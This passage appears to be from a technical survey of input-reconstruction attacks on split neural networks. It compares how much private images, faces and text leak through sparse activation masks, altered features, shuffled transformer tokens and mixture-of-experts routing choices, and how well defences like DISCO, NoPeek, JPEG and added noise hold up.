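Hoefler and colleagues trained a convolutional decoder for each kind of message to minimize squared error. The decoders had the same training budget and differed only in their input layer. They also passed the messages to the server's unmodified layers to test whether the server could still classify the pictures. The table shows SSIM on TinyImageNet, the larger pictures of Imagenette (160 by 160 pixels) and the faces of FaceScrub (48 by 48). All messages except the dense features were 95% sparse.

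| Message | Server accuracy, TinyImageNet | SSIM, TinyImageNet | SSIM, Imagenette | SSIM, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations (dense) | 53.1% | 0.559 | 0.561 | 0.840 |
| Positions with values | 52.2% | 0.435 | 0.420 | 0.754 |
| Positions alone | 49.8% | 0.428 | 0.400 | 0.751 |
| Block-shuffled positions | 18.6% | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.501 |
| Values at random positions | 16.2% | 0.145 | 0.216 | 0.290 |
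| Random mask | 15.5% | 0.142 | 0.214 | 0.276 |

Removing the values barely affected the reconstructions, while randomizing the positions made them about as poor as those from a random mask. An attacker who ignores the message and always returns the average picture would also score 0.145 on TinyImageNet.

A convolutional decoder is designed for input arranged in space, so it might be bad at using values in random order. To check this, Hoefler and colleagues tried two networks suited to unordered lists, one of which sorts the values first. Both had at least nine times as many parameters as the mask decoder but did no better than the average picture, at 0.144.

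The paper does not explain why the random mask gives 15.5% accuracy. With 200 equally common categories, a mask unrelated to the picture should lead the server to the right answer about 0.5% of the time. Some information about the picture may have reached the server in this control, or the test may have differed from its description. The reconstruction scores do not have this problem, since the random mask scores no better than the average picture.

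### What the values still add

The mask already shows roughly which activations were large and which were small, because it includes a unit only if its activation was large. The values sent with the mask add only how large those activations were, which may explain why the decoder gained so little from them.

The gain of 0.007 also comes from one modest decoder, so it does not set a limit on how much information the values contain. The values made a large difference to a gradient search, which reached an SSIM of 0.213 on TinyImageNet with positions and values but only 0.059 with positions alone. Each exact value gives the attacker an equation, though 409 equations are few for a picture of 12,288 numbers. A search with a strong prior, such as DRAG, might use those equations better, but the study did not try one.

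### Which part of the pattern matters

Hoefler and colleagues tested whether a mask works as a crude silhouette, with 1s wherever something in the picture stands out, by destroying one aspect of the pattern at a time. Shuffling the channels while keeping each one's spatial layout lowered SSIM from 0.428 to 0.136. Shuffling the locations within each channel lowered it to 0.132. Both results are at the level of the random mask, so neither the spatial layout nor the choice of channels is enough alone. This makes sense because a channel responds to a particular kind of pattern, such as an edge in one direction, and the decoder needs both what was detected and where.

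Another experiment tested a selection rule that keeps the same number of units in every channel, about three of the 64 at 95% sparsity. The attacker then learns nothing from how many units each channel keeps. Reconstructions from positions alone still reached an SSIM of 0.368, compared with 0.392 with the values included and 0.122 for values at random positions.

The decoder reached an SSIM of 0.158, barely above the control, when given only the number of kept units in each channel. Such counts can still reveal what a picture shows. In *Guessing Outputs of Dynamically Pruned CNNs Using Memory Access Patterns*, Wu, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) simulated a chip that skips zeros, which lets an attacker learn how many activations are nonzero in each channel of each layer. A small network trained on these counts correctly guessed the victim model's label for 77% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 64% of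 CIFAR-100 pictures. For AlexNet on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, it was right 24% of the time.

The two results are compatible. Wu and colleagues had counts from every layer, including the deep ones where the categories separate, and identifying one of 100 categories takes fewer than seven bits. An observation can therefore reveal that a picture shows a tumour even if it is useless for reconstructing the picture. *Privado* (2018) describes a related attack that predicted the labels of encrypted inputs from memory accesses at ReLU layers alone.

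### Recognizing people from a mask

For face images, the layer has 4,608 activations, and the device keeps about 230. Their positions take at most about 1,320 bits by the rate formula. Hoefler and colleagues reconstructed each face and tried to match it to one of the 211 people in the gallery.

| Message | Rank-1 | Rank-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 38.4% | 63.5% |
| Positions with values | 24.9% | 51.3% |
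| Positions alone | 24.5% | 49.5% |
| Positions alone, people new to the decoder | 20.8% | 45.3% |
| Block-shuffled positions | 1.1% | 12.0% |
| Values at random positions | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Random mask | 0.6% | 2.6% |
| Guessing | 0.47% | 2.4% |

In most of these tests, the decoder could have seen other photographs of the same people during training, so it might have recognized a person from the mask and returned a memorized face. To check this, the researchers repeated the test with a decoder trained on 60% of the people and evaluated on the other 40%, using five random splits. With positions alone, the right person still ranked first 20.8% of the time, about 44 times the rate expected from guessing. Memorization therefore explains only a small part of the result.

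SSIM can be misleading for faces. Given block-shuffled masks, the decoder returned something close to a generic face. These reconstructions had an SSIM of 0.501, well above the random mask's 0.276, but almost never identified the right person.

The shuffled masks may still have contained the person's identity. The victim network was trained to identify the 526 people in FaceScrub, and its server half identified the right person from 50.8% of the block-shuffled masks. This figure needs some caution because the random mask gave 18%, when chance would be 0.19%, the same oddity as on TinyImageNet. But the gap between 50.8% and 18% suggests that shuffling hindered the decoder more than it removed identity information. An attacker who only wants to identify the person could skip reconstruction and train a classifier on the masks.

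### Why gradient search fails on a mask

The trained decoder did much better than a gradient search on the same masks. On faces, the decoder reached an SSIM of 0.751 from positions alone, while the search reached 0.076. The search reached 0.436 when it was also given the values.

Because masks change only in jumps, the mismatch between two of them has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, which gives the search no direction. Hoefler and colleagues replaced it with a smoother objective to minimise:

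(average of the k largest activations outside the mask) − (average of the activations inside the mask)

This rewards pictures that activate the kept units strongly and the others weakly. It provides a gradient, but the original picture need not have the best score. Suppose again that the device keeps only unit A for the picture (0.6, 0.2). As long as x1 is at least 0.5 and x2 is at most 0.5, C is the largest unit outside the mask, and the objective is

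(x1 − 0.5) − (x1 − x2) = x2 − 0.5

The search therefore turns the second pixel completely black, although its true brightness is 0.2 and the mask already matched. For the first pixel, all values between 0.5 and 1 score equally well. On a real network, the search could similarly keep exaggerating the patterns that the kept units respond to, long after the mask is right. In the study, only total variation and a slight pull towards grey counteracted this.

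The controls also suggest that the objective was at fault. On faces, the search scored 0.161 with a block-shuffled mask and 0.143 with a random one, so the correct mask gave the worst result. More accurate information should not make a sound attack worse. Hoefler and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that a smoother version of top-k selection, a deeper image prior or a search inside an image generator might narrow the gap.

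Searches can work on other kinds of binary data. *From Bits to Images* (2012) reconstructed image patches from one-bit descriptors by optimization, without a training database. Each bit came from a simple difference within a patch, so it confined the patch to a half-space, as in one-bit compressed sensing. The trouble in the mask experiment comes from combining binary data with a deep network and an unsuitable objective.

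A decoder avoids the problem because its training never requires the gradient of a mask. Trained models can also invert much shorter codes, such as the perceptual hashes that services use to recognize known images. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) presents the first known attacks that approximate a picture from its PDQ or NeuralHash code. Both hashes are used to detect abuse material.

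The choice of attack can reverse the conclusion of a product audit. A company that ran only the gradient search would see an SSIM of 0.076 and might declare its masks safe, even though a server with a collection of face pictures could identify one user in five. The gradient search is a poor test of the leak because it scores worse than an uninformed guess: a decoder with a random mask reaches 0.276.

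### How much auxiliary data the decoder needs

Hoefler and colleagues varied the number of example pictures while keeping the amount of training the same. Positions alone gave an SSIM of 0.414 with 100,000 pictures and 0.173 with 100.

A decoder trained on only 100 pictures beat the gradient search, but the search had scored just 0.059, while the average picture scores 0.145. The decoder therefore recovered very little from the mask. The SSIM rose steadily with more data, so a small collection gives an attacker some information, but a good reconstruction takes far more pictures.

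The decoder's training examples do not need to show the same kinds of objects as the private images. A decoder trained on some of TinyImageNet's categories scored 0.405 on new pictures from those categories and 0.423 on pictures from others. The second group was probably easier to reconstruct, but there was no sign that the decoder depended on familiar subjects. Both groups came from the same dataset, so this test doesn't cover much larger differences, such as when a server trains its decoder on web photographs and the private images come from a hospital scanner or a night-time security camera.

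### Fewer bits, but not proportionally less leakage

At 95% sparsity, the positions take at most about 1/56 as many bits as the dense activations at 16-bit precision. If the random mask's SSIM of 0.142 is treated as zero, positions alone preserve about 69% of the dense features' advantage on TinyImageNet. At 98% sparsity, the positions take about half as many bits as at 95%, and SSIM falls to 0.349, which preserves about half of the advantage. These percentages are only a rough guide because SSIM does not measure information, but leakage clearly falls much more slowly than the number of bits sent.

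A device can also save bandwidth by quantization, which keeps every activation but rounds it to fewer bits. Hoefler and colleagues tried one, two, four and eight bits per activation, and compared methods at settings where the server's accuracy was about 44% to 46%. Reconstructions from positions alone had an SSIM of 0.481, compared with 0.499 from positions with values and 0.538 from all activations rounded to four bits. At similar accuracy, masks leaked slightly less than quantized features and took fewer bits.

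The message sizes are calculated, not measured on a network. Real masks contain regularities that a good compressor could exploit, so the actual messages could be smaller and still leak just as much.

The pattern held when the researchers moved the split to other stages of ResNet-18. Positions alone closely followed positions with values in both SSIM and server accuracy, and values at random positions stayed near the control. Inputs leaked at every depth, but only the deeper splits let the server classify well from a sparse message. The result is not limited to ResNet, since positions alone were also just below positions with values in VGG11 and in MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet-Lite, which were designed for small devices. Whether it holds for transformers remains open. Some transformers discard whole tokens to save work, so the set of patches they keep is itself a mask, and *Position Matters*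 (2026) examines inversion after such token reduction.

### Fixed and random masks as defences

A device could stop the positions from leaking information about the picture by keeping the same units for every picture. Hoefler and colleagues tested such a static mask, chosen in advance to cover units that matter for the task. The values at those positions still leak information about the picture, because a decoder can learn what each one means.

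The static mask was also nearly useless to the server. Accuracy was only 11% at 3.2 bits per unit, the rate for keeping 20% of the activations at 16-bit precision. The picture-dependent mask, sent without any values, reached 44% at 0.47 bits per unit. However, the server had not been retrained to work with a fixed selection, and retraining might make the static mask practical.

Placing the values at new random positions for every picture stops nearly all of the measured reconstruction, but it also prevents the server from interpreting the message. Randomized top-k is a compromise, because most of the kept units still depend on the picture.

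The 2023 result was encouraging because the device had few activations to choose from. It kept 3 of 128, which allows only 341,376 possible masks, so the positions carry at most about 18 bits. A TinyImageNet mask at 95% sparsity keeps a similar fraction of a much longer list and carries up to 2,350 bits. The blurry reconstructions in the 2023 test therefore do not show that 97% sparsity is safe in general. A privacy claim should state the total size of the message, because similar sparsity percentages can correspond to 18 bits or several thousand.

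Sparsity gave some protection in the August study. Compared with sending the dense features, sending only the largest activations lowered SSIM on TinyImageNet from 0.559 to 0.435 and rank-1 identification from 38.4% to 24.9%. Many people were still identifiable, and dropping the values to send only the positions hardly improved protection. The researchers' own earlier design performs reasonably well because it adds noise to the positions too. Designs that encrypt or blur the values but treat the positions as harmless do not perform as well.

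### From top-k masks to natural zeros

All the masks in the August study came from top-k selection in software. By contrast, a chip that skips multiplications by zero exposes the natural mask left by the ReLU, in which the number of active units varies from picture to picture.

Natural masks could leak more or less than top-k masks. If half of the 8,192 units were active, the mask could carry up to 8,192 bits, more than three times as many as at 95% sparsity. But many of the extra 1s would mark weak activations, which may carry little information about the picture.

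Dosovitskiy and Brox tested natural masks in 2015, while studying what AlexNet's layers retain. They set every nonzero activation to the same positive number and reconstructed pictures from the result. In the first fully connected layer, this hardly changed the reconstructions, so nearly all the recoverable information was in the pattern of zeros. Removing the weaker half of the nonzero activations before making the rest equal, which comes close to top-k selection, made the reconstructions only slightly worse. Removing a random half degraded them much more.

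The values mattered more in the convolutional layers. They also mattered much more after Dosovitskiy and Brox retrained AlexNet to reconstruct pictures instead of classifying them. They found that features stored a picture in this binary code of positions only when the network was trained for classification, which included randomly switching off units.

*Respect the model* (2024) recorded which units a picture activated throughout an image classifier, then replaced the picture with a blank input while forcing the same units on and off. The network classified almost as accurately as before. This shows that the on/off pattern carries the picture's category, but it does not show how much of the picture an attacker could recover.

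In their attack on protected memory, Jo and colleagues reconstructed text from masks measured on real hardware. They considered a gradient search, but the binary record gave too weak a signal, so they tested candidate words instead. With 100 monitored neurons, the reconstructions had BLEU scores above 0.95 for all five models they tried.

Jo and colleagues also found that the choice of neurons matters more than the number. If an attacker knows only whether each neuron is active, telling 32,000 tokens apart takes at least 15 neurons, and more if their activity is predictable. A neuron that is active for half of all tokens can provide a full bit of information, but one that is active for 1.5% provides only about 0.11 bits. They therefore picked neurons that were jointly as informative as possible. For OPT-6.7b, the sparsest of their models, about 80 well-chosen neurons sufficed, while 100 random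 ones gave a BLEU score below 0.1. With too few neurons, the reconstructions tended to get details wrong that could not be inferred from context. One reconstruction from 40 neurons was perfect except that it changed the year 1984 to 2001.

None of these studies includes a comparable experiment on photographs. Hoefler and colleagues gave their decoder the exact mask, and Wu and colleagues simulated their memory accesses. A real memory system fetches several neighbouring values at once, so an attacker may see only whether a group contains anything nonzero. When Wu and colleagues imitated this with groups of eight, their accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64% to 41%, still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Reconstruction is likely to suffer more, because it requires knowing exactly which unit was active and where.

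## Experiments with altered features: pruning, compression, noise and shuffling

Besides keeping only its largest activations, a device can remove whole channels, compress its feature maps, shuffle their order or add noise before it sends them. Researchers know exactly what each alteration did, so these defences also serve as controlled tests of how reconstruction degrades. Reconstruction scores depend heavily on whether the attacker also knew about the alteration.

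### Removing channels

In DISCO, the paper that introduced the LM attack, Singh and colleagues also proposed a defence of the same name. A small extra network on the device, the pruning network, selects which channels to remove for each picture, so the removed channels differ from one message to the next. During training, an inverse network adjusts to reduce its reconstruction error, while the pruning network adjusts to increase that error. Another term in the training loss penalises any drop in classification accuracy.

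Lei and colleagues tested DRAG, their guided-diffusion search, on CLIP-ViT-B/16 split after layer 12, with half of the channels removed. The attacker had the network's weights but neither the pruning network nor the list of removed channels. MS-SSIM fell from 0.67 to 0.08, the worst result of the four search methods they tried. DRAG searched for a picture whose full set of features matched features with half the channels removed. Probably no realistic picture has such features, so matching them more closely only moved the search further from the original.

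Removed channels have smaller values on average than the others, so the attacker can simply leave the channels with the smallest averages out of the comparison. With this change, DRAG's MS-SSIM rose to 0.46. The table shows the results for CLIP at each strength of DISCO and of another defence, NoPeek.

| Defence on CLIP, layer 12 | Task accuracy | DRAG, unaware of the defence | DRAG, aware |
|---|---|---|---|
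| None | 79.9% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DISCO, 10% of channels removed | 79.2% | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| DISCO, 20% removed | 79.0% | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| DISCO, 50% removed | 78.0% | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| NoPeek, weak | 79.3% | not tested | 0.55 |
| NoPeek, medium | 78.7% | not tested | 0.49 |
| NoPeek, strong | 77.9% | not tested | 0.45 |

On DINOv2, removing half the channels with DISCO lowered DRAG's score from 0.76 to 0.57, but the score returned to 0.76 when the attack ignored the low-activity channels. DISCO therefore gave no measurable protection against an attacker who knew of it, and it lowered DINOv2's accuracy by about one point. The test used only 30 pictures, but the recovery in score is far too large to be due to chance.

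Knowing about the defence was not enough for every attack to succeed. On CLIP with half the channels removed, the same remedy raised GLASS's score only from 0.15 to 0.24 and LM's from 0.16 to 0.17. Both attacks had already failed at this depth without any defence.

### Training the network to leak less

NoPeek leaves the message complete and changes the network that produces it. It adds a penalty based on distance correlation to the training objective. Distance correlation is high when pictures that differ a lot also have features that differ a lot. The penalty pushes the device's layers towards features that separate the categories but contain little other information about how two pictures differ.

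At the strongest setting, DRAG scored 0.45 on CLIP and 0.50 on DINOv2, where accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Lei and colleagues noticed that the search reached much smaller feature distances than on the unprotected network but produced worse pictures. This suggests that the features determine the picture less, so at least part of the protection is real.

The scores of 0.08 for DISCO and 0.45 for NoPeek do not show which defence is stronger, because the two attackers had different knowledge. The attacker facing NoPeek had the retrained weights, so every candidate picture went through the same altered layers as the private one. The attacker facing DISCO did not have the pruning network. When both attackers could account for the alteration, the scores were 0.46 for DISCO and 0.45 for NoPeek. An attacker who tried to invert NoPeek's features with the original public CLIP weights would be comparing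 them with features from a different network, and would probably score much lower than 0.45. A defender may not be able to keep the retrained weights or the pruning network from attackers for long, since the device has to store both.

### Retraining the attack on altered features

An attacker who can query the device can train an inverse network without knowing how the device alters its features. The training pairs already contain the altered features, so the network learns to invert them.

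Ren and colleagues tested FIA-Flow, their one-step attack, on features from the end of ResNet-50's first stage. Without a defence, it reached a PSNR of 30.0 decibels, and a classifier named the right category for 71.3% of the reconstructions. The DISCO defence lowered these figures to 26.8 decibels and 59.0%, and NoPeek combined with random noise lowered them to 27.7 decibels and 62.2%. Against DISCO, an untrained-network search had a slightly higher PSNR than FIA-Flow, at 27.1 decibels, but the classifier named the right category for only 35.9% of its reconstructions.

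Perera and colleagues retrained their own method and several older ones on ConvNeXt features altered in one of two ways. The first used DISCO to remove 40% of the channels. The second used JPEG, the common compression format for photographs. JPEG divides a grid of values into eight-by-eight blocks, describes each block as a sum of smooth and finely varying patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest ones. The researchers set the JPEG quality to 3 out of 100, which in the usual implementation makes the rounding steps up to 17 times as large as at quality 50.

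| ConvNeXt features | Change in task accuracy | PSNR (decibels) | LPIPS | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 20.78 | 0.171 | 65.9 |
| DISCO | −2.0 points | 18.68 | 0.227 | 60.2 |
| JPEG, quality 3 | −0.8 points | 16.78 | 0.353 | 37.7 |

JPEG, which was not designed to protect privacy, damaged the reconstructions far more than DISCO did and reduced accuracy less than half as much. One likely reason is that channels overlap in what they record about each place in the picture, so the 60% that DISCO leaves can partly make up for the missing ones. JPEG removes fine spatial variation from every channel. ConvNeXt averages over all positions before it classifies, so its accuracy hardly depends on that variation, but an attacker needs it to redraw the outlines of objects. The comparison did not include a server that has to locate objects, and it covers only one network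 and one setting of each alteration.

The retrained attacks differed more on altered features than on the originals. FID measures how closely a set of reconstructions resembles real photographs, with lower scores being better. The new method's FID was better than that of the best older method by 0.7 points on the original features, 1.6 with DISCO and 9.3 with JPEG. Perera and colleagues attribute this to their flow receiving the features throughout generation, which they say matters more when it has to generate more of the picture. A plain decoder scored only 3.3 on segmentation with JPEG, so testing with that attack alone would make the defence look almost perfect.

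### Shuffling the tokens of a transformer

A device can defend a vision transformer's inputs with almost no overhead by randomly shuffling the patch tokens. The transformer's layers treat the tokens as a set, so the server computes the same classification whatever their order. The attacker then has to work out how the patches fit together.

A transformer needs information about where each patch came from, so before the first layer it adds to each token a positional embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the patch's position. Shuffling changes the order of the tokens but leaves traces of these numbers in them, so they still carry information about their original positions.

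Lei and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict a token's position from its contents after layer 12 of CLIP. It was right for 21.4% of tokens, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 196 positions. Most of its wrong predictions were close to the correct position. The average distance from the correct position, counted in steps along the rows and columns of the 14 by 14 grid, was 2.34, compared with about 9.3 for random placement.

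The attacker then has to use these predictions to assign each token a different position. Suppose the classifier gives one token a probability of 0.6 for position 7 and 0.1 for position 8, and gives another token 0.5 and 0.4. Both fit position 7 best. Putting the first at 7 and the second at 8 has a joint probability of 0.24, while the reverse has 0.05, so the attacker chooses the first arrangement. The standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best arrangement for all 196 tokens.

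When about a fifth of the positions were correct, the two searches without a trained prior failed. DRAG and GLASS produced degraded pictures, some of which still showed the main features of the original.

In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi obtained a much better result with a stronger predictor. They used two transformers of the same design, one trained to classify (ViT-B/16) and one trained to fill in hidden patches (MAE-B/16). On ViT-B/16, shuffling reduced the SSIM of an ordinary convolutional decoder from 0.700 to 0.246, averaged over the split points, which suggests strong protection against a decoder that doesn't first restore the token order. A single-layer linear predictor placed nearly all tokens correctly after the early layers but far fewer after the deep ones. A small transformer that received all the tokens together remained accurate throughout, presumably because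 it can use relationships between patches, for example that a roof belongs above its windows.

After this predictor had put the tokens back in order, the decoder did about as well at several split points as it had without shuffling. The 21.4% on CLIP may therefore be due more to the small classifier than to what the tokens contain, although the two studies used different networks.

### Dropping and merging tokens

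Dropping tokens removes information that no reordering can restore directly. Leggio and colleagues call their attack SARA, and it deals with gaps as follows:

1. The position predictor assigns each received token to its most likely place. If two tokens compete for one place, the attack keeps the more confident prediction.
2. A second network estimates the missing tokens from the ones present. For its training, the attacker takes complete sets of features, blanks some tokens at random and has the network restore them.
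3. A decoder trained on ordinary, complete features turns the result into a picture.

One set of experiments reduced the number of tokens after every block on the device, either by dropping tokens at random or by merging similar ones. For each split point, the amount of reduction was chosen for the best balance between accuracy and resistance to the attack, with more weight on accuracy. With the split after four blocks of ViT-B/16, for example, the best setting for random dropping discarded 40 tokens per block, leaving 36 of the 196. Classification accuracy stayed close to its original level.

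SARA's reconstructions from ViT-B/16 were only moderately worse with these settings, except at the last split points, where they were much worse. On MAE-B/16, SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every depth. MAE-B/16 was trained to reconstruct hidden patches, so its tokens probably contain a good deal of information about their neighbours. Sending only a fifth of its tokens therefore does not hide the other four fifths of the picture.

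After ten blocks of ViT-B/16, the best merging setting removed every patch token and left only the classification token, which the network uses to summarize the whole image. SARA doesn't use that token, so its failure there doesn't show how much another attack could recover from the token alone.

Leggio and colleagues also tried to remove positional information from the tokens. They deleted the positional embeddings on the device and retrained its blocks one at a time, so that the unchanged server still gave nearly the same outputs. When SARA was retrained on the new features, shuffling now kept SSIM between 0.36 and 0.39 for ViT-B/16 split after two to eight blocks. On MAE-B/16, SSIM rose from 0.38 to 0.50 as the split moved deeper. Training the device's blocks directly against a position predictor lowered SSIM at the deepest MAE-B/16 split to 0.38 and reduced accuracy there by one point,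 but it reduced accuracy on ViT-B/16 by 6 to 13 points.

SSIM may overstate how well shuffling protects an image. It compares two pictures place by place, so a correctly recovered patch in the wrong place adds little to the score. But a patch of 16 by 16 pixels can still show part of a face or a few letters, even when misplaced.

### Noise, averaging and retraining

Of these alterations, added noise is the closest to what an attacker with a probe faces. Suppose the device in the two-pixel example adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each output for the picture (0.6, 0.2). The attacker can still estimate x1 as C + 0.5 and x2 as C + 0.5 − A. The typical error is 0.1 for x1 and 0.14 for x2, because the estimate of x2 combines two noisy values.

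If the device processes the same picture 100 times with fresh noise, the attacker can average the messages. Averaging n independent errors divides their typical size by √n, so the errors shrink to 0.01 and 0.014. Averaging does not help against rounding, because a device that rounds its outputs to the nearest 0.25 sends A as 0.5 and C as 0 every time.

A device can prevent such averaging by reusing the same noise whenever it processes the same picture. *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation* (2021) applied a more elaborate version of averaging to pictures disguised by InstaHide, which mixes each private picture with others and scrambles the signs of the pixels. The attack finds several disguised images that contain the same private picture, then uses a trained network to combine them and remove what they don't share. It needed far fewer than the 50 copies an earlier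 attack relied on.

With only one message, the attacker can still train on noisy features. Suppose some property of the pictures varies around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the device sends it with noise of standard deviation σ. A decoder trained on clean features takes the message at face value and has a mean squared error of σ². The best decoder for noisy features multiplies the message by 1/(1 + σ²), which pulls uncertain readings towards the average, and its error is

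σ² / (1 + σ²)

At σ = 0.5, the first decoder's error is 0.25 and the retrained decoder's is 0.20, so retraining makes little difference. At σ = 2, the errors are 4 and 0.8. An attacker with no leaked activations can get an error of 1 by always guessing the average. The first decoder's error is four times that, while the retrained decoder still recovers some information about the input.

In *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing*, Okada and Nishio (2026) added Gaussian noise to the features of a ResNet-18 that classifies CIFAR-10 pictures, and attacked them with an inverse network trained only on noise-free features. The reconstructions' SSIM fell from about 0.5 without noise to below 0.1 at σ = 0.5, and levelled off at around 0.04 from σ = 1. The classifier's accuracy fell from 89% to below 50% at σ = 1.1. A small adapter on the device, trained to correct the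 features before the noise was added, kept accuracy at about 88% at σ = 1 and above 84% at σ = 1.5.

SSIM would have collapsed for an unprepared decoder in any case, so these curves can't establish the privacy they suggest, which is almost perfect with a loss of about one point of accuracy. The adapter makes the result even harder to interpret, because it may protect the signal from noise of fixed strength by making the signal stronger. If so, an attacker who retrained on the adapter's output would benefit too. Okada and Nishio assume that attackers have no access to the adapter. Their SSIM curves with and without it nearly coincide, but the attack they tested ignores both the noise and the adapter, so it could not have revealed whether the adapter helps an attacker who retrains.

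Retraining an attack on noisy features does not always overcome the noise. *Privacy-preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy* (2022) reports that an inverse network remained very sensitive to noise even though it was trained on noisy features, and attributes this to overfitting. The paper calls its defence excellent at privacy budgets below 500. A budget near 500 provides no meaningful formal guarantee, because it lets the probability of a message differ between two inputs by a factor of up to e⁵⁰⁰. Any protection at that budget has to come from the weakness of the attack, and a better-trained attack might recover more of the input.

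### Accuracy against fidelity

Xia and colleagues measured the trade-off more fairly, because they trained their attacks with full access to the defended network and its training data. They split a VGG11 after two convolutional layers and measured the mean squared error of reconstructed CIFAR-10 test images. All the defended versions also pass the features through an eight-channel bottleneck.

| Defence | Task accuracy | Reconstruction error |
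|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 0.0014 |
| Bottleneck alone | 90.9% | 0.0041 |
| With a distance-correlation penalty | 89.5% | 0.0082 |
| With NoPeek and noise | 87.2% | 0.0159 |
| With adversarial training and noise | 87.8% | 0.0336 |

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the first and last rows correspond to 28.5 and 14.7 decibels. For comparison, always returning a uniform average colour would give an error of about 0.06 on CIFAR-10. The best of these defences raised a well-informed attacker's error to more than half that level and lowered accuracy by about four points. That is useful protection, but the effect is much smaller than the collapse in Okada and Nishio's curve.

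Accuracy can fall more slowly than fidelity because classification relies on large differences between features, while accurate reconstruction also needs the small ones. Suppose the features of cats and dogs lie 10 units apart, while those of two particular cats lie half a unit apart. Noise of 2 units hides which cat it is, but cats and dogs can still be told apart. Xia and colleagues train the device's layers to place each category in a tight cluster far from the others. Across seven defences, this raised the average reconstruction error from 0.0179 to 0.0200 with no loss of accuracy.

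This arrangement fails to protect privacy when the task itself reveals private information. On the FaceScrub faces, adversarial training with noise raised the error from 0.0011 to 0.0155 but cut accuracy from 86.7% to 80.1%. More importantly, the task was to recognise the person, so the server still identified the person about four times in five.

### Designed alterations and measurement error

A designed alteration has to leave enough information for the server to do its job, which sets a minimum on how much leaks. Measurement error sets no such minimum, because nobody checks that the picture can still be classified from a power trace, and a poor probe may record almost nothing about the picture.

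Unlike measurement error, the disturbance in *Adversarial Representation Sharing* (2022) is aimed at the attacker. The user first trains a substitute for the attacker's decoder, then calculates a small disturbance to the features that makes it fail. Random noise of the same size would probably disrupt the decoder much less. But the disturbance targets a particular decoder, so one that the attacker retrained on disturbed features might reconstruct inputs better.

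*CapRecover* (2025) proposes that the device add fresh noise to its features for every picture and subtract the same noise in the next layer, which leaves the result and the accuracy unchanged. This could thwart someone who reads the features between the two steps, but it doesn't protect against the server, because the device removes the noise before transmitting.

Packet loss in a network is closer to measurement error because it removes values at random. Okada and Nishio simulated packet loss by setting random activations to zero. The unmodified classifier's accuracy collapsed once about half the activations were missing, while a classifier with an adapter trained for such losses stayed above 90% accuracy with three quarters missing. The adapted classifier's features spread the relevant information over more positions, which would presumably also help an attacker with an incomplete measurement.

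Real measurements contain both random noise and errors that repeat, such as a sensor that always reads too low, a clock that drifts or a reading that blends several activations. Averaging reduces only the random noise. The attacker must learn to correct the other errors from examples, usually collected on a second copy of the device, and those corrections may not fit the victim's device exactly. Retraining on JPEG-compressed features avoids this mismatch because software applies the same rounding on every machine.

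## Experiments on language models: text from expert selections and hidden states

Jo and colleagues recovered text from a mask, a record of which neurons were active, in models with a ReLU. Many large language models run only part of each layer for each token, and a record of which parts ran is another kind of mask, whatever activation function the model uses.

### How a model chooses experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A token passes through such a layer as follows:

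1. The router rescales the token's hidden state to a standard size and computes a score for every expert, each a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state plus a constant.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax function turns the selected scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
4. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds the weighted sum of their outputs to the hidden state.

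Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2.1, 0.3, 1.7 and −0.5, and the router picks the two highest. It picks the first and third, with weights of about 0.6 and 0.4, so the mask is 1, 0, 1, 0. As with the top-k masks of images, someone who sees only the mask learns that both selected experts outscored the other two.

Each layer has its own router and experts, so each token produces one mask per layer. The hidden state also contains information about earlier tokens, so the same word can go to different experts in different sentences.

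### Text from exact selections

*Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text* (Nuriyev and Kulp, 2026) tests how much text these masks reveal. Nuriyev and Kulp attacked gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, which has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each. They ran it on 100 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in passages of 32 tokens, and recorded the selections. They then trained decoders to turn the selections back into tokens, and tested the decoders on 10 million other tokens. The decoders received only the set of four experts at each layer, without scores or weights.

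| Decoder | Right token ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer network, one token at a time | 63.1% | 80.3% | 84.3% |
| Transformer, whole passage at once | 91.2% | 94.3% | 94.8% |

In a passage of 32 tokens, the single-token decoder gets about 12 wrong on average and the transformer about three.

Reading the whole passage helps the transformer in two ways. The masks of later tokens contain some information about earlier ones, because the model mixes earlier tokens into later hidden states. The transformer also learns which words tend to occur together, so it can use the surrounding tokens to choose between two tokens with similar masks. Its first guess is right more often than the single-token decoder's top ten guesses include the right token, so using context only to choose among those ten could not have produced this result.

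Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure the two effects separately. The difference matters for privacy because knowledge of ordinary English helps recover a missing word in a common phrase but hardly helps recover a password. OpenWebText contains some passwords and access keys, but they barely affect an average over all tokens.

### Why 363 bits do not guarantee recovery

There are C(32, 4) = 35,960 ways to pick four experts out of 32, so one layer's mask carries at most log₂ 35,960, or about 15.1 bits. Over 24 layers the limit is

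24 × log₂ C(32, 4) ≈ 363 bits per token

The model's vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so identifying one takes log₂ 201,088 ≈ 17.6 bits. The expert selections in a single layer therefore can't distinguish all the tokens, but the selections in all 24 layers together can carry about 20 times the bits needed.

But as with image masks, the count is only an upper limit. If every layer repeated the first layer's choice, the formula would still give 363 bits, although the trace would contain at most 15.1. Nuriyev and Kulp estimated the entropy of the selections at each layer, which accounts for some experts being chosen more often than others, and got a sum of 206 bits. Even that is too high, because it counts information shared between layers once for each layer, and layers 1 to 7 overlapped a lot. Some of the remaining bits describe the context instead of the token. Two tokens that always went to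 the same experts would be indistinguishable however large the total was.

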